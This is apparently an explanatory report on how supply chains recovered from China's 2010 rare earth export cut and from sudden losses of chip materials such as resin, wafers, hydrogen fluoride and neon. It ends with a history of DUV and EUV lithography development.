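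The French think tank Ifri noted that exporters were using up the quota quickly and that shipping delays were common, so a fall in exports to Japan could have been unrelated to the islands. Some researchers who looked at Japanese customs records found no clear drop in arrivals. Wang and colleagues reply that these records are too coarse to settle the question, because they give only monthly totals and lump cheap cerium together with valuable elements such as dysprosium.

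The survey suggests that the embargo was incomplete. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, reports that 45% of the 31 firms surveyed had goods stopped at customs, 35% failed to get export licences, and 25% met new licensing procedures they could not satisfy. A full ban would probably have hit nearly all of them in the same way. The most likely explanation is an undeclared order that customs offices enforced unevenly for about two months.

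Japanese companies and officials acted as if the threat was real. Vekasi analysed monthly import data from 2005 to 2014 and found that Japan spread its purchases over more countries after September 2010, after allowing for quotas and prices. The United States faced the same quotas but showed no such reaction to the stoppage. This is good evidence that Japanese buyers believed the threat was real, but they would have behaved the same way in response to a rumour.

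### A large price rise and little harm

Rare earth prices kept rising long after shipments resumed. They peaked in the middle and second half of 2011, when terbium and europium cost about ten times as much as before and cerium about 45 times as much. Oil prices, by comparison, roughly quadrupled in the 1974 shock. Rare earth prices then fell gradually. In March 2012 the United States, Japan and the European Union took China to the WTO. They won in 2014, and China abolished the quotas in 2015.

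Even so, the economic damage abroad was small. *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* attributes this to opportunities to expand supply elsewhere, China's difficulty in administering an embargo, and the market's quick adjustment. Gholz concludes that dependence on imported rare earths threatens national security less than many had feared.

Limits on China's rare earth exports were hard to administer because the quantities were small and the government did not fully control mining. Japan imported 28,500 tons in all of 2010, which would fit into one medium-sized cargo ship. Vekasi cites an estimate that almost half of Chinese rare earth exports before 2010 came from illegal mines, and Chinese authorities reportedly seized 769 tons of smuggled material in 2011.

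Buyers also got around the restriction by importing through other countries. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, used Japanese customs data to show that Japan's imports from Vietnam rose from 334 tons in 2009 to 1,282 tons in 2011, although Vietnam was not yet producing much itself. Laos, which had no working rare earth mine, appeared as a source in 2011. China's recorded share of Japan's imports fell from 82% in 2010 to 49% in the first half of 2012. But Vietnam and Laos together supplied almost 15% in that period, and much of the Vietnamese material had come from Chinese mines. Japan's actual dependence on China was therefore probably closer to 60% than to 49%.

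The stoppage also lasted only two months. Japanese companies had several months of magnets in storage when it began, so most could wait. Meanwhile, factories in China that needed Japanese parts containing rare earths began to complain, which Seaman thinks was an important reason China let shipments resume. The stoppage therefore provides little evidence of how long it takes to replace a supplier, and the shortage and high prices that followed provide much more.

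### Measuring the responses

The rule of thumb for closing a gap uses time lags, ramp rates and ceilings that Sprecher and colleagues measured from this episode. They chose 40 actors, with at least one for each step between the mine and the finished product, and gathered news articles, press releases and annual reports about them. For each incident they recorded the date, what happened, who was involved and the source. They sorted the incidents by type of response, such as opening a mine or replacing a magnet, which gave a dated sequence of 220 events. They checked their work against interviews with 16 experts and industry production statistics.

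The estimates cover neodymium-iron-boron magnets and the metals in them. Ramp rates are percentages of the total market at the start of the crisis, and time lags are ranges because companies differed.

| Response | Time lag | Ramp rate per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mining outside China | 1–13 years | 4% of the market | size of ore reserves |
| Recycling | 5–8 years | under 1% of the market | past production and the recycling rate |
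| Substitution | months to 5 years | 10% of the market | 20–50% of the market |
| Less rare earth in each magnet | 2–3 years of research, then 1–5 years to introduce | 15% of the market | 50% of dysprosium content |
| Stockpiling | none | immediate | size of the stock |

Sprecher and colleagues trust these figures only to the order of magnitude, because the industry is secretive and its companies differ so much.

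Substitution contributed the most, although an earlier study based on expert opinion had concluded that replacing rare earths was often difficult or impossible. The quickest step was to use a weaker magnet with less rare earth, which a manufacturer could do almost at once. About 20% of one large supplier's customers did so, and another 10% switched to samarium-cobalt magnets. Some makers of audio equipment and factory machinery redesigned their products and had almost entirely stopped using rare earth magnets about two years after the crisis.

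Makers of consumer goods needed several months to make a change, carmakers about a year because of strict regulation, and aerospace and defence companies up to five years. This fits Mancur Olson's argument about essential uses, since loudspeaker makers could give up strong magnets more easily than aircraft makers could.

Recycling drew a lot of attention but achieved very little. The database contained as many recycling events as substitution and reduced-content events combined. In October 2010 the Japanese government invited companies to apply for subsidies worth about 42 billion yen ($513 million), and 62 of the 160 qualifying projects were for recycling. Companies announced at least seven recycling plants for 2011 to 2013, yet the amount of recycled magnet material on the market stayed negligible. Used magnets are hard to recycle because they are small, oxidise easily and vary in composition.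 A firm that starts recycling magnets from computer hard drives needs five to eight years to reach 40 tons a year, and another two to ten years to reach 400 tons a year.

Scrap from the magnet factories was more useful because nobody had to collect it from discarded products. According to Seaman, some magnet producers learned to meet up to 30% of their raw material needs with it.

### Old mines and new ones

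Mines outside China produced about 3,500 tons of rare earths a year before the 2010 export cut and 16,000 tons in 2014. Output began to rise within a year of the cut. Sprecher and colleagues explain that existing mines were mainly extracting other metals and recovered little of the rare earths in their ore. High prices made it worthwhile to recover more, which did not require finding a new deposit or opening a pit.

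A new mine took between 4 and 13 years from announcement to first production. It also needs a plant to separate the metals and a way to deal with toxic and radioactive waste. Dozens of small exploration companies announced projects after 2010, but the ones that could help within a few years were already under way. The Australian company Lynas got approval for its processing plant in Malaysia in 2007, three years before the export cut. Mitsubishi UFJ, a Japanese bank, bought almost 10% of Lynas in 2011, and the plant started producing in 2013.

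The fastest growth in any year was about 5,000 tons, from 2012 to 2013. That is a ramp rate of roughly 4% of China's 2010 output of 130,000 tons. Growth slowed the year after.

### Panic stockpiling

Sprecher and colleagues think existing stocks were large enough that prices should have risen much less than they did. But buyers feared that their stocks would run out before they could switch to other materials, so many bought more instead of using what they had.

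Santoku, a large Japanese rare earth trader, had about a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet factories, which it had promised to recycle but had stored because recycling was unprofitable. During the crisis its customers insisted that it hold two years' supply, so it had to buy another year's worth at peak prices. When prices fell, it could not recover the difference from its customers. In this part of the industry, smaller companies lost billions of yen and larger ones tens of billions.

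If companies that account for 20% of demand all add a year's use to their stocks in the same year, they buy twice as much as normal and total demand rises by 20%. In 2010, that increase would have been larger than the whole shortfall in production. Stockpiling made sense for each company because rare earths cost little compared with the cars or machines that contained them, but together the companies made the shortage worse.

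Part of the problem was that the companies with the most to lose did not hold the stocks. Magnets come in too many varieties to store for every need, so it is better to store rare earth oxides and make the required alloy later. The smelters that would do this have limited resources, and carmakers and electronics companies did not fund them to do it. After the crisis, Japanese carmakers kept 6 to 12 months of stock, but European companies still kept only 2 to 5 weeks. Sprecher and colleagues' interviewees generally recommended 3 to 9 months.

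### The arithmetic of recovery

Sprecher and colleagues put the shortfall at about 20,000 tons a year in a market of about 130,000, or 15.4%. Substitution reduced demand by about 10% of the market each year, and mines outside China added about 4%. Together they closed 14 percentage points a year:

15.4 ÷ 14 = 1.1 years

Adding a lag of up to a year for the first new supply and the first redesigned products gives about 2.1 years. This is close to the actual recovery time, since Sprecher and colleagues found that the supply chain made up for the disruption in about two years.

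The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ramp rates come from the same episode as the two-year figure. The estimated recovery time also depends on the size of the shortfall. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that global supply fell by about 30,000 tons, which would take a little over two and a half years to recover from. Substitution affects the estimate even more. With new mining alone, closing a 20,000-ton gap would have taken almost five years, including the lag.

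A complete and lasting stop to Chinese exports would have been much harder to make up for. In 2010 the quota allowed about 30,000 tons, and mines elsewhere produced about 3,500, so buyers outside China would have lost roughly 90% of their legal supply. If they had cut their use by 10% of the old level each year (3,350 tons) and new supply had grown by 5,000 tons a year, the best rate observed, closing the gap would have taken 3.6 years, or about four and a half with a one-year lag. If substitution could have replaced at most 20% of their use, the lowest maximum in the table's range, it would have taken more than five and a half years, including the lag. Higher prices might have sped this up, but the 5,000 tons was the growth in a single good year, after prices had already risen at least tenfold.

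After 2012, substitution and new supply together more than replaced what was actually lost, because companies that had redesigned their products to use less rare earth did not switch back. This helped buyers but hurt the new mines.

### Innovation outside China

The crisis also pushed companies to use less dysprosium. Hitachi and other magnet makers placed it more precisely within the magnet, a method called grain boundary diffusion, and after three years some magnets contained up to 50% less of it. The basic research had taken two to three years, but researchers had finished it before the crisis while trying to make magnets more resistant to heat. The method had been too expensive to use until the price of dysprosium rose sharply. Moving from small-scale to mass production took another 6 to 24 months, and getting the new magnets into finished products could take up to five years.

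Alfaro and colleagues measured this kind of innovation across whole industries. They estimated each manufacturing industry's exposure to the shortage from how much of each rare earth it needed, directly or through its suppliers, and how hard that element was to replace. They then collected around 30,000 patents related to rare earths and used a language model to identify those for using less of the elements or replacing them, and to match each to an industry. They compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010.

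Outside China, industries that were more exposed by one standard deviation (a typical difference between industries) had 7.4% more rare-earth-saving patents after the shock. Their exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3% in total from 2010 to 2018. Neither effect was clear in China, where manufacturers still had cheap rare earths.

A boom in electric cars and wind turbines could have produced some of the same patents, but Alfaro and colleagues point out that the surge disappeared after 2015, when China lifted its restrictions. They also control for government subsidies and total patents in each industry. The export result is weaker evidence of benefit because it compares industries within a country, so it cannot show whether manufacturers did better than they would have without the cut.

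In one economic model of the export cut, countries outside China lose considerably and China gains a lot if technology cannot change. If companies can redirect their research, the losses outside China almost vanish. But the model compares the economy before and after this adjustment and doesn't estimate how long it takes. The best clue to the timing comes from patents. For example, the South Korean company Daesung Electric applied for a patent on a position sensor without rare earth magnets about a year after prices had peaked, and gave the price increase as its reason. The sensor still had to go into production and then into customers' products.

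### Mining spread out and magnet making did not

Sprecher and colleagues found that rare earth mining became less concentrated across countries after the crisis. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from just over 9,400 to around 7,400, corresponding to a drop in China's share from about 97% to 86%. Magnet production became more concentrated over the same years, as Chinese producers gained market share and Japan only maintained its share. By the time of the study, magnet production was more concentrated than mining.

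Competition among magnet makers does not mean buyers are safe from export controls, because one government can restrict all the companies in its country at once. The largest magnet maker had 12% of the world market, and the concentration index for companies was only about 300, which would normally suggest healthy competition.

The quotas made China a more attractive place to make magnets. A factory there could buy rare earths at the domestic price while its foreign competitors paid far more, and some Japanese manufacturers moved production to China. Sprecher and colleagues conclude that China succeeded in using its dominance in mining to attract the later, more profitable stages of production. They did not see this as an immediate danger, because companies outside China still knew how to make the magnets.

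Most of the entirely new mining projects stopped once prices fell. Molycorp, the American company that had bought the Mountain Pass mine in 2009, went bankrupt soon after reopening it. The mine restarted in 2018 under a new owner, MP Materials, in which a Chinese mining company held a minority stake.

Japan kept more of its gains, partly because its government and companies went on paying for alternatives. Vekasi found that China supplied about 60% of Japan's rare earth imports by weight in early 2018, down from more than 90% from 2005 to 2010. Since then Japan's demand has grown faster than its new sources of supply, and its dependence has climbed back to around 70%, according to Institute of Energy Economics figures in *Lessons from Japan’s efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*. China still does about 90% of the world's rare earth processing, and in April 2025 it restricted exports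 of six rare earths and of rare earth magnets. However, Evenett (2026) found in *Divide and Rule* that China's magnet exports were unusually high in the six months after a trade truce with the United States in late 2025.

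## Sudden losses of chip materials, 1993 to 2022

Chipmakers have suddenly lost important materials several times since the 1990s, through accidents, export controls and war. They have less freedom to adapt than many manufacturers had when rare earths ran short after 2010. Those manufacturers could use a weaker magnet or redesign a product, but a chip factory has tuned its process to particular materials from particular plants. It uses small quantities, though, so a few months of stock are cheap to hold.

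### The resin fire of 1993

Most chips sit in a black plastic housing moulded from a compound containing epoxy resin. On 4 July 1993 an explosion at Sumitomo Chemical's plant in Niihama, in western Japan, killed one person and injured three. A leaking valve had probably let other chemicals into a tank of solvent, according to the Japanese Failure Knowledge Database's *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*.

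The plant made about 60% of the world's supply of this resin, and Sumitomo estimated that about 80% of all chips used it. The news service Tech Monitor traced this concentration to a price war in the late 1980s. Producers could compete only on price because the resin was a standard product, and the price war left Sumitomo as the only large producer. Sumitomo put all its production in one place to save money.

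Sumitomo and most of its customers held only one or two months' supply, and the company first expected to need at least six months to restart. Within weeks it arranged to buy resin equal to more than half of its usual output from other Japanese producers. If all of this resin was on top of what those producers normally made, the loss shrank from 60% of world supply to less than 30%, which stocks of one to two months could cover for three to seven months. But the other producers had made only 40% of the world's resin before the fire, so they would have had to raise output by about three quarters. They may have sold Sumitomo some resin that would otherwise have gone to other customers.

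Dow Chemical had closed a resin plant in 1991 because it was unprofitable. Restarting it would have cost $3 million to $5 million, in a year when world chip sales were about $77 billion. Dow would restart it only if Sumitomo agreed to buy five years' output, which Sumitomo did not want to do. Dow's condition was reasonable, because it would probably have lost the business again once Niihama reopened.

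The fire had done little damage to one of Sumitomo's two production lines, and the company restarted production around the beginning of December, five months after the explosion. Meanwhile, resin makers in Japan and Taiwan had raised their output, though Tech Monitor reported that particular grades might still run short over the winter. The American chip industry association then announced that the danger of a shortage had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. Memory chip prices had already risen because buyers feared a shortage. Chip orders exceeded shipments by 12% in July and 8% in August, and the association suspected that nervous customers had ordered more than they needed. By October, orders and shipments were equal.

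### Wafers and resin after the 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami in north-eastern Japan stopped production at two silicon wafer plants. One, Shin-Etsu's plant at Shirakawa in Fukushima prefecture, had met about 22% of world demand for wafers in 2010, according to DIGITIMES Asia. The other belonged to the American company MEMC. Jelinek (2011) calculated in *Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material* that the two plants together made a quarter of the world's wafers.

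In early April analysts thought there were enough 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size, to last through May. The Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011) reported that one analyst expected Shirakawa to return to full strength only in October. But both companies were back at full capacity by July, according to an analyst quoted in The Register's *Tech titans say sayonara to Japan in quake wake* (2012), and large inventories had covered most of the gap. Shin-Etsu also tried to make more wafers at its other plants.

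Stocks were enough because losing a quarter of the supply for four months leaves a shortfall of one month's normal use. The real loss was probably smaller, since plants usually recover in stages.

The earthquake also hit Mitsubishi Gas Chemical and Hitachi Chemical, which together made over 80% of the world's BT resin, according to TrendForce's *DRAM supply chain were affected* (2011). BT resin (bismaleimide-triazine) is used in the substrate, the small circuit board that connects a chip to the rest of a device. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, which made about half of the world's supply, first planned to reach a quarter of its normal output in April. It then announced that it hoped for full output from the beginning of May, less than two months after the earthquake (Electronics News, *Mitsubishi's production of vital electronic chip epoxy resin to resume*). Substrate makers told DIGITIMES in April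 that both companies were recovering faster than expected.

Shin-Etsu has remained one of the largest wafer makers, but some Japanese makers of finished electronics lost world market share after the earthquake. Their customers could easily switch brands, whereas a fab has to test new wafers before switching to them.

### How a chipmaker approves a new material

Procedures differ between companies, but the qualification of a new chemical usually goes through these steps:

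1. The supplier sends samples from several production batches with its own analysis of the impurities. The chipmaker repeats the measurements and often inspects the supplier's plant, because every later batch has to match the samples.
2. Engineers try the material on test wafers that go through only the affected steps. With an etching acid, they measure how quickly and evenly it removes a film and count the particles it leaves behind. This takes a few weeks.
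3. They split a batch of real wafers, process one half with the old material and the other half with the new one, and send both through the whole fab. For an advanced chip this takes about three months.
4. They test the finished chips electrically and compare the yields.
5. They package some of the chips and run them hot at raised voltage, commonly for 1,000 hours (six weeks), to find faults that would otherwise appear only after years of use.
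6. They inform their customers, who may want to run tests of their own, and then switch production lines over one at a time.

The second to fifth steps take five or six months in total if nothing goes wrong. If the new material lowers the yield, the supplier has to change its product and the engineers have to start again with test wafers.

One reason chip materials need so much testing is that they must be very pure. The neon in chipmaking lasers must be 99.999% pure, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry, so at most 10 parts per million can be anything else. Acids that touch the wafer must be much purer, and suppliers advertise their best grades at up to twelve nines, or one part of impurity in a trillion. Tiny amounts of metal can make transistors leak current. Even switching to a purer acid can lower the yield, because engineers timed the process for the old one.

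The other reason is that faults show up late. Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, each worth $10,000 if all its chips work, and switches to a new acid without testing it. The acid lowers the yield by five percentage points, but the first affected chips reach electrical testing only after three months. By then 150,000 wafers have the same fault, and the fab has lost $75 million, almost certainly more than it saved by buying a cheaper acid.

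A chipmaker can shorten the wait by keeping a second supplier approved at all times, but it then has to buy regularly from both. It can also try the new material first in less sensitive steps, or begin full production before the last tests are finished and accept the risk. The quickest option is often to buy the same product from another of the supplier's plants.

### Japan's controls on sales to South Korea

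On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter rules for exporting photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers. Fluorinated polyimide is a plastic used mainly in foldable displays, so it matters much less for chips. Exporters could still sell all three materials, but from 4 July they needed a licence for each contract instead of one covering many shipments. Japan's government said that South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly, while news media described the rules as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

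In the first five months of 2019, South Korea bought 94% of its imported fluorinated polyimide, 92% of its photoresist and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan, according to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019). Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024) gives lower shares from 2018 customs data, with 21% for polyimide, 88% for photoresist and 32% for hydrogen fluoride. The customs categories also cover many products outside the controls. The controls on photoresist applied to the type used in EUV lithography, which is less than 1% of the photoresist category by weight.

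Makioka and Zhang estimated the effect of the controls by comparing Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of the same materials to other countries and of other chemicals, before and after July 2019. To check whether the results could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times as if the controls had applied to some other product or country. Their data end in May 2021.

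#### Hydrogen fluoride: a real change of supplier

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 and recovered only slightly. Estimates in an earlier version of the study (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) work out to falls of about 92% in the second half of 2019, 83% in 2020 and 85% in early 2021, all relative to 2017.

South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, because it bought more from the United States and Taiwan. Its imports from China kept growing, as they had before the controls. Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by about 95% after the controls began, and Makioka and Zhang raise the possibility that some of this acid went on to South Korea. That would be routing around the controls rather than replacing Japanese supply.

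South Korean companies also made more of the materials themselves. Paik reported at the time, in *Material company Soulbrain confident of localization with government support*, that Samsung and SK hynix had been reluctant to use domestic materials, which they considered worse than Japanese ones. The government subsidized domestic production, and the controls gave chipmakers a reason to test the domestic materials. Makioka and Zhang found that production in South Korea rose after the controls, both at Korean firms and at the local subsidiaries of Japanese firms.

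The Blue Roof's *Two Years After Japan's Trade War, South Korea's Material Industry is Thriving* claimed that Korean producers had "easily replaced" Japanese imports. The trade data support this only for hydrogen fluoride, and only in part, because suppliers from other countries also took some of Japan's share. The Korean industry also depended on imports. Chinese companies make the raw acid that others purify for chipmaking, so some of Korea's growing imports from China may have been the starting material for Korean products.

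The speed of the switch is harder to judge. Total imports were stable within three months, but that doesn't prove the fabs had switched by then, because the customs category mixes the purest acid with ordinary grades. Chipmakers could have been using up their stocks of the Japanese acid while they tested others.

#### Photoresist and polyimide: still mostly Japanese

Japanese photoresist exports to South Korea jumped in July 2019, probably because buyers rushed to stock up. They dipped for a few months and then returned to their old level. On 20 December Japan again allowed licences covering three years of photoresist shipments but kept its restrictions on the other two materials (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

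Samsung found another way to get the restricted EUV photoresist. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in the third quarter of 2019, mostly because of a higher price per kilogram, not a larger quantity. The resist South Korea bought from Belgium in 2018 cost about $5.50 a kilogram, while EUV resist costs about $3,500 to $4,400, so Makioka and Zhang infer that South Korea had started buying the expensive kind. This fits news reports that Samsung was buying EUV resist from a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and imec, a Belgian research institute.

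South Korea had therefore changed the country it bought from but still relied on a Japanese company's technology. The switch took less than three months, too little time to qualify a product from scratch, so Samsung had probably tested it earlier or could skip some tests because it already knew JSR's resists.

Trade in fluorinated polyimide did not visibly change, but the controlled grades were such a small part of the customs category that a fall in them could easily have gone unnoticed.

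The effect on South Korea's chip output is unclear. Chip exports fell in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory chips was weak at the time. Imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6% in the third quarter, and Makioka and Zhang suggest that companies postponed purchases until they were sure of their chemical supply. But the average Dutch machine cost about $17 million in 2018, so a few late deliveries could cause a large fall in a single quarter.

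### Ukrainian neon in 2022

Most lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet lasers filled mainly with neon. EUV machines work differently, but even the most advanced chips need deep-ultraviolet lithography for many of their layers.

Neon makes up a tiny part of air, and large steelworks can capture it when they separate air to get oxygen. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the Soviet Union equipped many of its steelworks to collect neon and other rare gases for experimental laser weapons. Most steelworks built after the Soviet collapse lacked this equipment because sales of the gases did not cover its cost. Ukraine kept its old steelworks running and became the main supplier.

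Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made 45–54% of the world's chip-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). Other estimates of Ukraine's share go up to 70%. Production figures roughly support this range. The optics society SPIE puts the two firms' combined output at 25,000 to 35,000 cubic metres a month, or about 270 to 380 tonnes a year. That was enough to supply 50–70% of the roughly 540 tonnes chipmakers used each year.

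Both companies had stopped production by 11 March 2022, about two weeks after Russia's invasion. Estimates of chipmakers' stocks ranged from one to twelve months' supply, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. With half of the supply gone, those stocks would have lasted two months to two years. In mid-2022 Russia, another large producer, restricted its own exports of these gases.

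Chipmakers had been through a smaller version of this shock in 2014, when Russia occupied Crimea. Ukraine supplied about 70% of their neon at the time, and neon prices reportedly rose by more than 600%, according to staff at the US International Trade Commission. Makers of lithography lasers then reduced how much neon their machines consume.

Other neon suppliers could expand without finding a new deposit. Jones (2022) points out in *Why there's a neon shortage* that producers can separate neon from air anywhere, whereas nickel and palladium come from mines in a few places. Neon producers need equipment to capture and purify the gas, and every new source has to pass chipmakers' tests. China already produced a lot of neon, and a South Korean steel producer had started a neon project in January 2022, a month before the invasion. Fabs could also recycle more of the gas.

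The large chipmakers did not report stopping production for lack of neon. When other suppliers had made up for the loss is less clear, because companies buy chip-grade neon under private contracts. Bombing destroyed much of Mariupol, so chipmakers could not wait for Ingas to restart, as Sumitomo's customers had done in 1993.

| Material lost | Share before the loss | Stocks | What filled the gap | Time to recover | Old supplier afterwards |
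|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy resin, 1993 | 60% of world output | 1–2 months | other makers, stocks, then repair | 5 months | restarted; later share unclear |
| Silicon wafers, 2011 | 25% of world output | enough for about 2½ months | stocks, other plants, repair | 4 months | kept its market |
| BT resin, 2011 | over 80% (two firms) | unclear | repair | about 2 months | kept its market |
| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | 32–44% of Korean imports | unclear | US, Taiwanese, Chinese and Korean suppliers | total imports hardly fell | lost about 85% of its Korean sales |
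| EUV photoresist, 2019 | about 90% of Korean photoresist imports | bought in July 2019 | Japanese joint venture in Belgium | under 3 months | kept its market |
| Neon, 2022 | about half of world output | 1–12 months | stocks, then probably other producers and recycling | uncertain | Ingas lost its base in Mariupol |

### What a lost supplier costs its customers

Famous shortages may give a misleading picture, since journalists and researchers remember the materials that worried everyone. Economists have studied larger samples. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 natural disasters that struck the United States between 1978 and 2013 and each did more than $1 billion of damage. Listed American companies must name any customer accounting for more than 10% of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could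 identify firms whose supplier had its headquarters in a disaster area and compare their sales growth with that of other firms.

The suppliers' sales growth fell by 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points in the three quarters after a disaster. Their customers' growth fell by 2 to 3 points, against an average growth rate of 10%. These suppliers accounted for about 2.5% of their customers' costs. If customers could substitute as easily as in the σ = 1 case, a 4.5% loss at the supplier would lower the customers' output by about 0.1% (4.5% × 0.025). The actual effect was 20 to 30 times as large, which is much closer to what a fixed recipe would produce.

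Barrot and Sauvagnat then separated out suppliers whose products are hard to replace, judging this by whether the supplier's industry sells specialised goods, how much the supplier spends on research, and how many patents it holds. When a disaster hit one of these suppliers, its customers' sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. When a disaster hit any other supplier, the effect was small and usually indistinguishable from chance. The disasters did not hit the hard-to-replace suppliers any harder, so the difference probably comes from the difficulty of replacing them.

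Overall, customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales their suppliers lost, and they did not make up those sales later. The study locates each supplier by its headquarters, although many plants are elsewhere. This weakness would make the measured effect too small. The effect on customers was strongest three to five quarters after the disaster, later than the effect on suppliers. Inventories could explain part of the delay.

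### Weeks and years

*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015), a working paper that became a journal article in 2019, studied the American factories of Japanese companies in the first months after the 2011 earthquake. Inputs from Japan made up 22% of these factories' costs, compared with 1% at other firms. The paper used monthly customs records to compare the Japanese-owned firms with other multinational companies, weighted to match them in size and industry.

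Each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico were used as a substitute for its output because monthly production figures were not available. After the earthquake, output fell immediately and by about the same percentage as imported inputs, as expected if σ, the elasticity of substitution between imported and other inputs, were close to zero. If σ were 1 and the firms kept their other inputs the same, losing half of an input that makes up 22% of costs would lower output by only about 14%.

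They also estimated σ more directly from the six months before and after the earthquake. For Japanese-owned firms, it was 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's workers and machines. For other firms that bought inputs from Japan, σ between Japanese and other materials was between 0.42 and 0.62. With σ at 0.2, losing half of the input in the same example would lower output by about 31%.

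These factories bought mostly from their own parent companies, often parts that nobody else made, so they are probably an extreme case. Exports to Canada and Mexico are only a rough measure of output. The estimates for other firms are higher but still low.

Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects of the same earthquake through supply links inside Japan. They found losses among the customers and suppliers of firms in the disaster area, and among firms one or more links further away. They estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Akimitsu cites this work as evidence that the failure of one hard-to-replace supplier can affect everything that depends on it. However, the study used yearly data, and its estimate of σ between different inputs was slightly above 1, far higher than the estimates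 for the first six months.

The low short-run estimates are compatible with the quick recoveries of 1993 and 2011, because customers did not have to substitute much. They used stocks until the old plant or another approved producer could supply them. Similarly, the American factories that Boehm and colleagues studied were importing parts at normal levels by October 2011, mostly because Japanese producers were working again.

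A real change of supplier takes longer. Hydrogen fluoride is the best example among the chip materials, and even its replacement came from countries that already made the acid. None of these cases required anyone to invent a product or learn a process that only one company had mastered. Repair also depends on the old supplier wanting to return, and a government that has imposed an export control may not let it.

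How much stock a chipmaker needs depends roughly on how long it takes to qualify a new supplier. If qualification takes six months and the lost supplier provided half of the material, the chipmaker needs enough stock for three months of normal use. If the lost supplier was its only one, it needs enough for six. Resin users in 1993 had one or two months of stock when they lost 60% of their supply. Without the extra resin from other producers, they would have run out in two to three and a half months, well before Sumitomo restarted in December.

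## How long advanced lithography took to develop

A chipmaker that loses access to the most advanced lithography machines cannot switch to another supplier, because somebody has to develop a new machine first. South Korea could switch when it lost its Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2019, because other countries already made the acid. ASML took about five years to bring immersion DUV lithography, which prints with 193-nanometre ultraviolet light through a film of water, from the first serious work to mass production, and 22 years to do the same with EUV. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led the market before ASML, also tried to develop EUV machines but gave up.

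### How an immersion DUV machine works

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip. A lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and projects it onto a wafer coated with photoresist. Chuma (2005), in *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, gives the standard formula for the finest detail it can print:

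resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ reflects process conditions and cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure.

An immersion machine uses light from an argon-fluoride laser. Its lens is more than 1.2 metres tall and weighs over a tonne, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. In air the lens's NA could not exceed 1, but with water between the lens and the wafer it reaches 1.35. With k₁ at 0.27, the resolution formula gives just under 39 nanometres. Finer patterns need multi-patterning, which means exposing a layer several times.

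The wafer lies on a magnetically levitated stage. The machine exposes one field of up to 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, moving the mask and the wafer in step past a strip of light. Because the lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its size, the mask must move four times as fast as the wafer. ASML's machines have two wafer stages, so the machine can measure one wafer dry while it exposes another under water. The newest models process more than 6,000 wafers a day.

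Immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, let chipmakers keep using their existing masks, resists and most of their optics, according to *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman 2023), a history published by ASML. But bubbles in the water blurred the image, and stray droplets reacted with the resist. ASML added a ring around the last lens element, called an immersion hood, to hold the water in place. The hood eventually let the stage move three times as fast with a tenth of the defects.

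### The path of EUV light

Air and glass absorb the 13.5-nanometre light used in EUV lithography, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes how ASML and its subsidiary Cymer produce the light. A generator shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres wide, into a vacuum vessel. A weak laser pre-pulse spreads each droplet into a larger, thinner target. The main pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser, then turns the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light in all directions.

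A curved collector mirror gathers part of this light and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner. More mirrors inside direct it onto the mask, which is a patterned mirror. The projection mirrors then shrink the image and cast it on the wafer.

Even the best mirrors reflect less than 70% of EUV light. Ten reflections at 67% each leave about 2% (0.67¹⁰), and other losses reduce it further. Exposing 100 wafers an hour takes roughly half a watt at the wafer, so the source has to send about 200 watts into the scanner. The laser needs more than 20 kilowatts to produce those 200 watts, because only about 5% of its energy becomes usable EUV light and much of that is lost at the collector and in the surrounding gas.

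The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth. Kaiser (2019), of the German optics company Zeiss, gives their error as 50 picometres, equivalent to a bump a tenth of a millimetre high on a mirror the size of Germany. A less sensitive resist tends to print cleaner lines but needs more light, which slows the machine down.

A light source's usable power is lower than the power it can briefly reach. Each part of the wafer has to receive the right amount of light to within a fraction of a percent, so the source holds some power back to correct for weak pulses. The first sources at customers held back about 45%.

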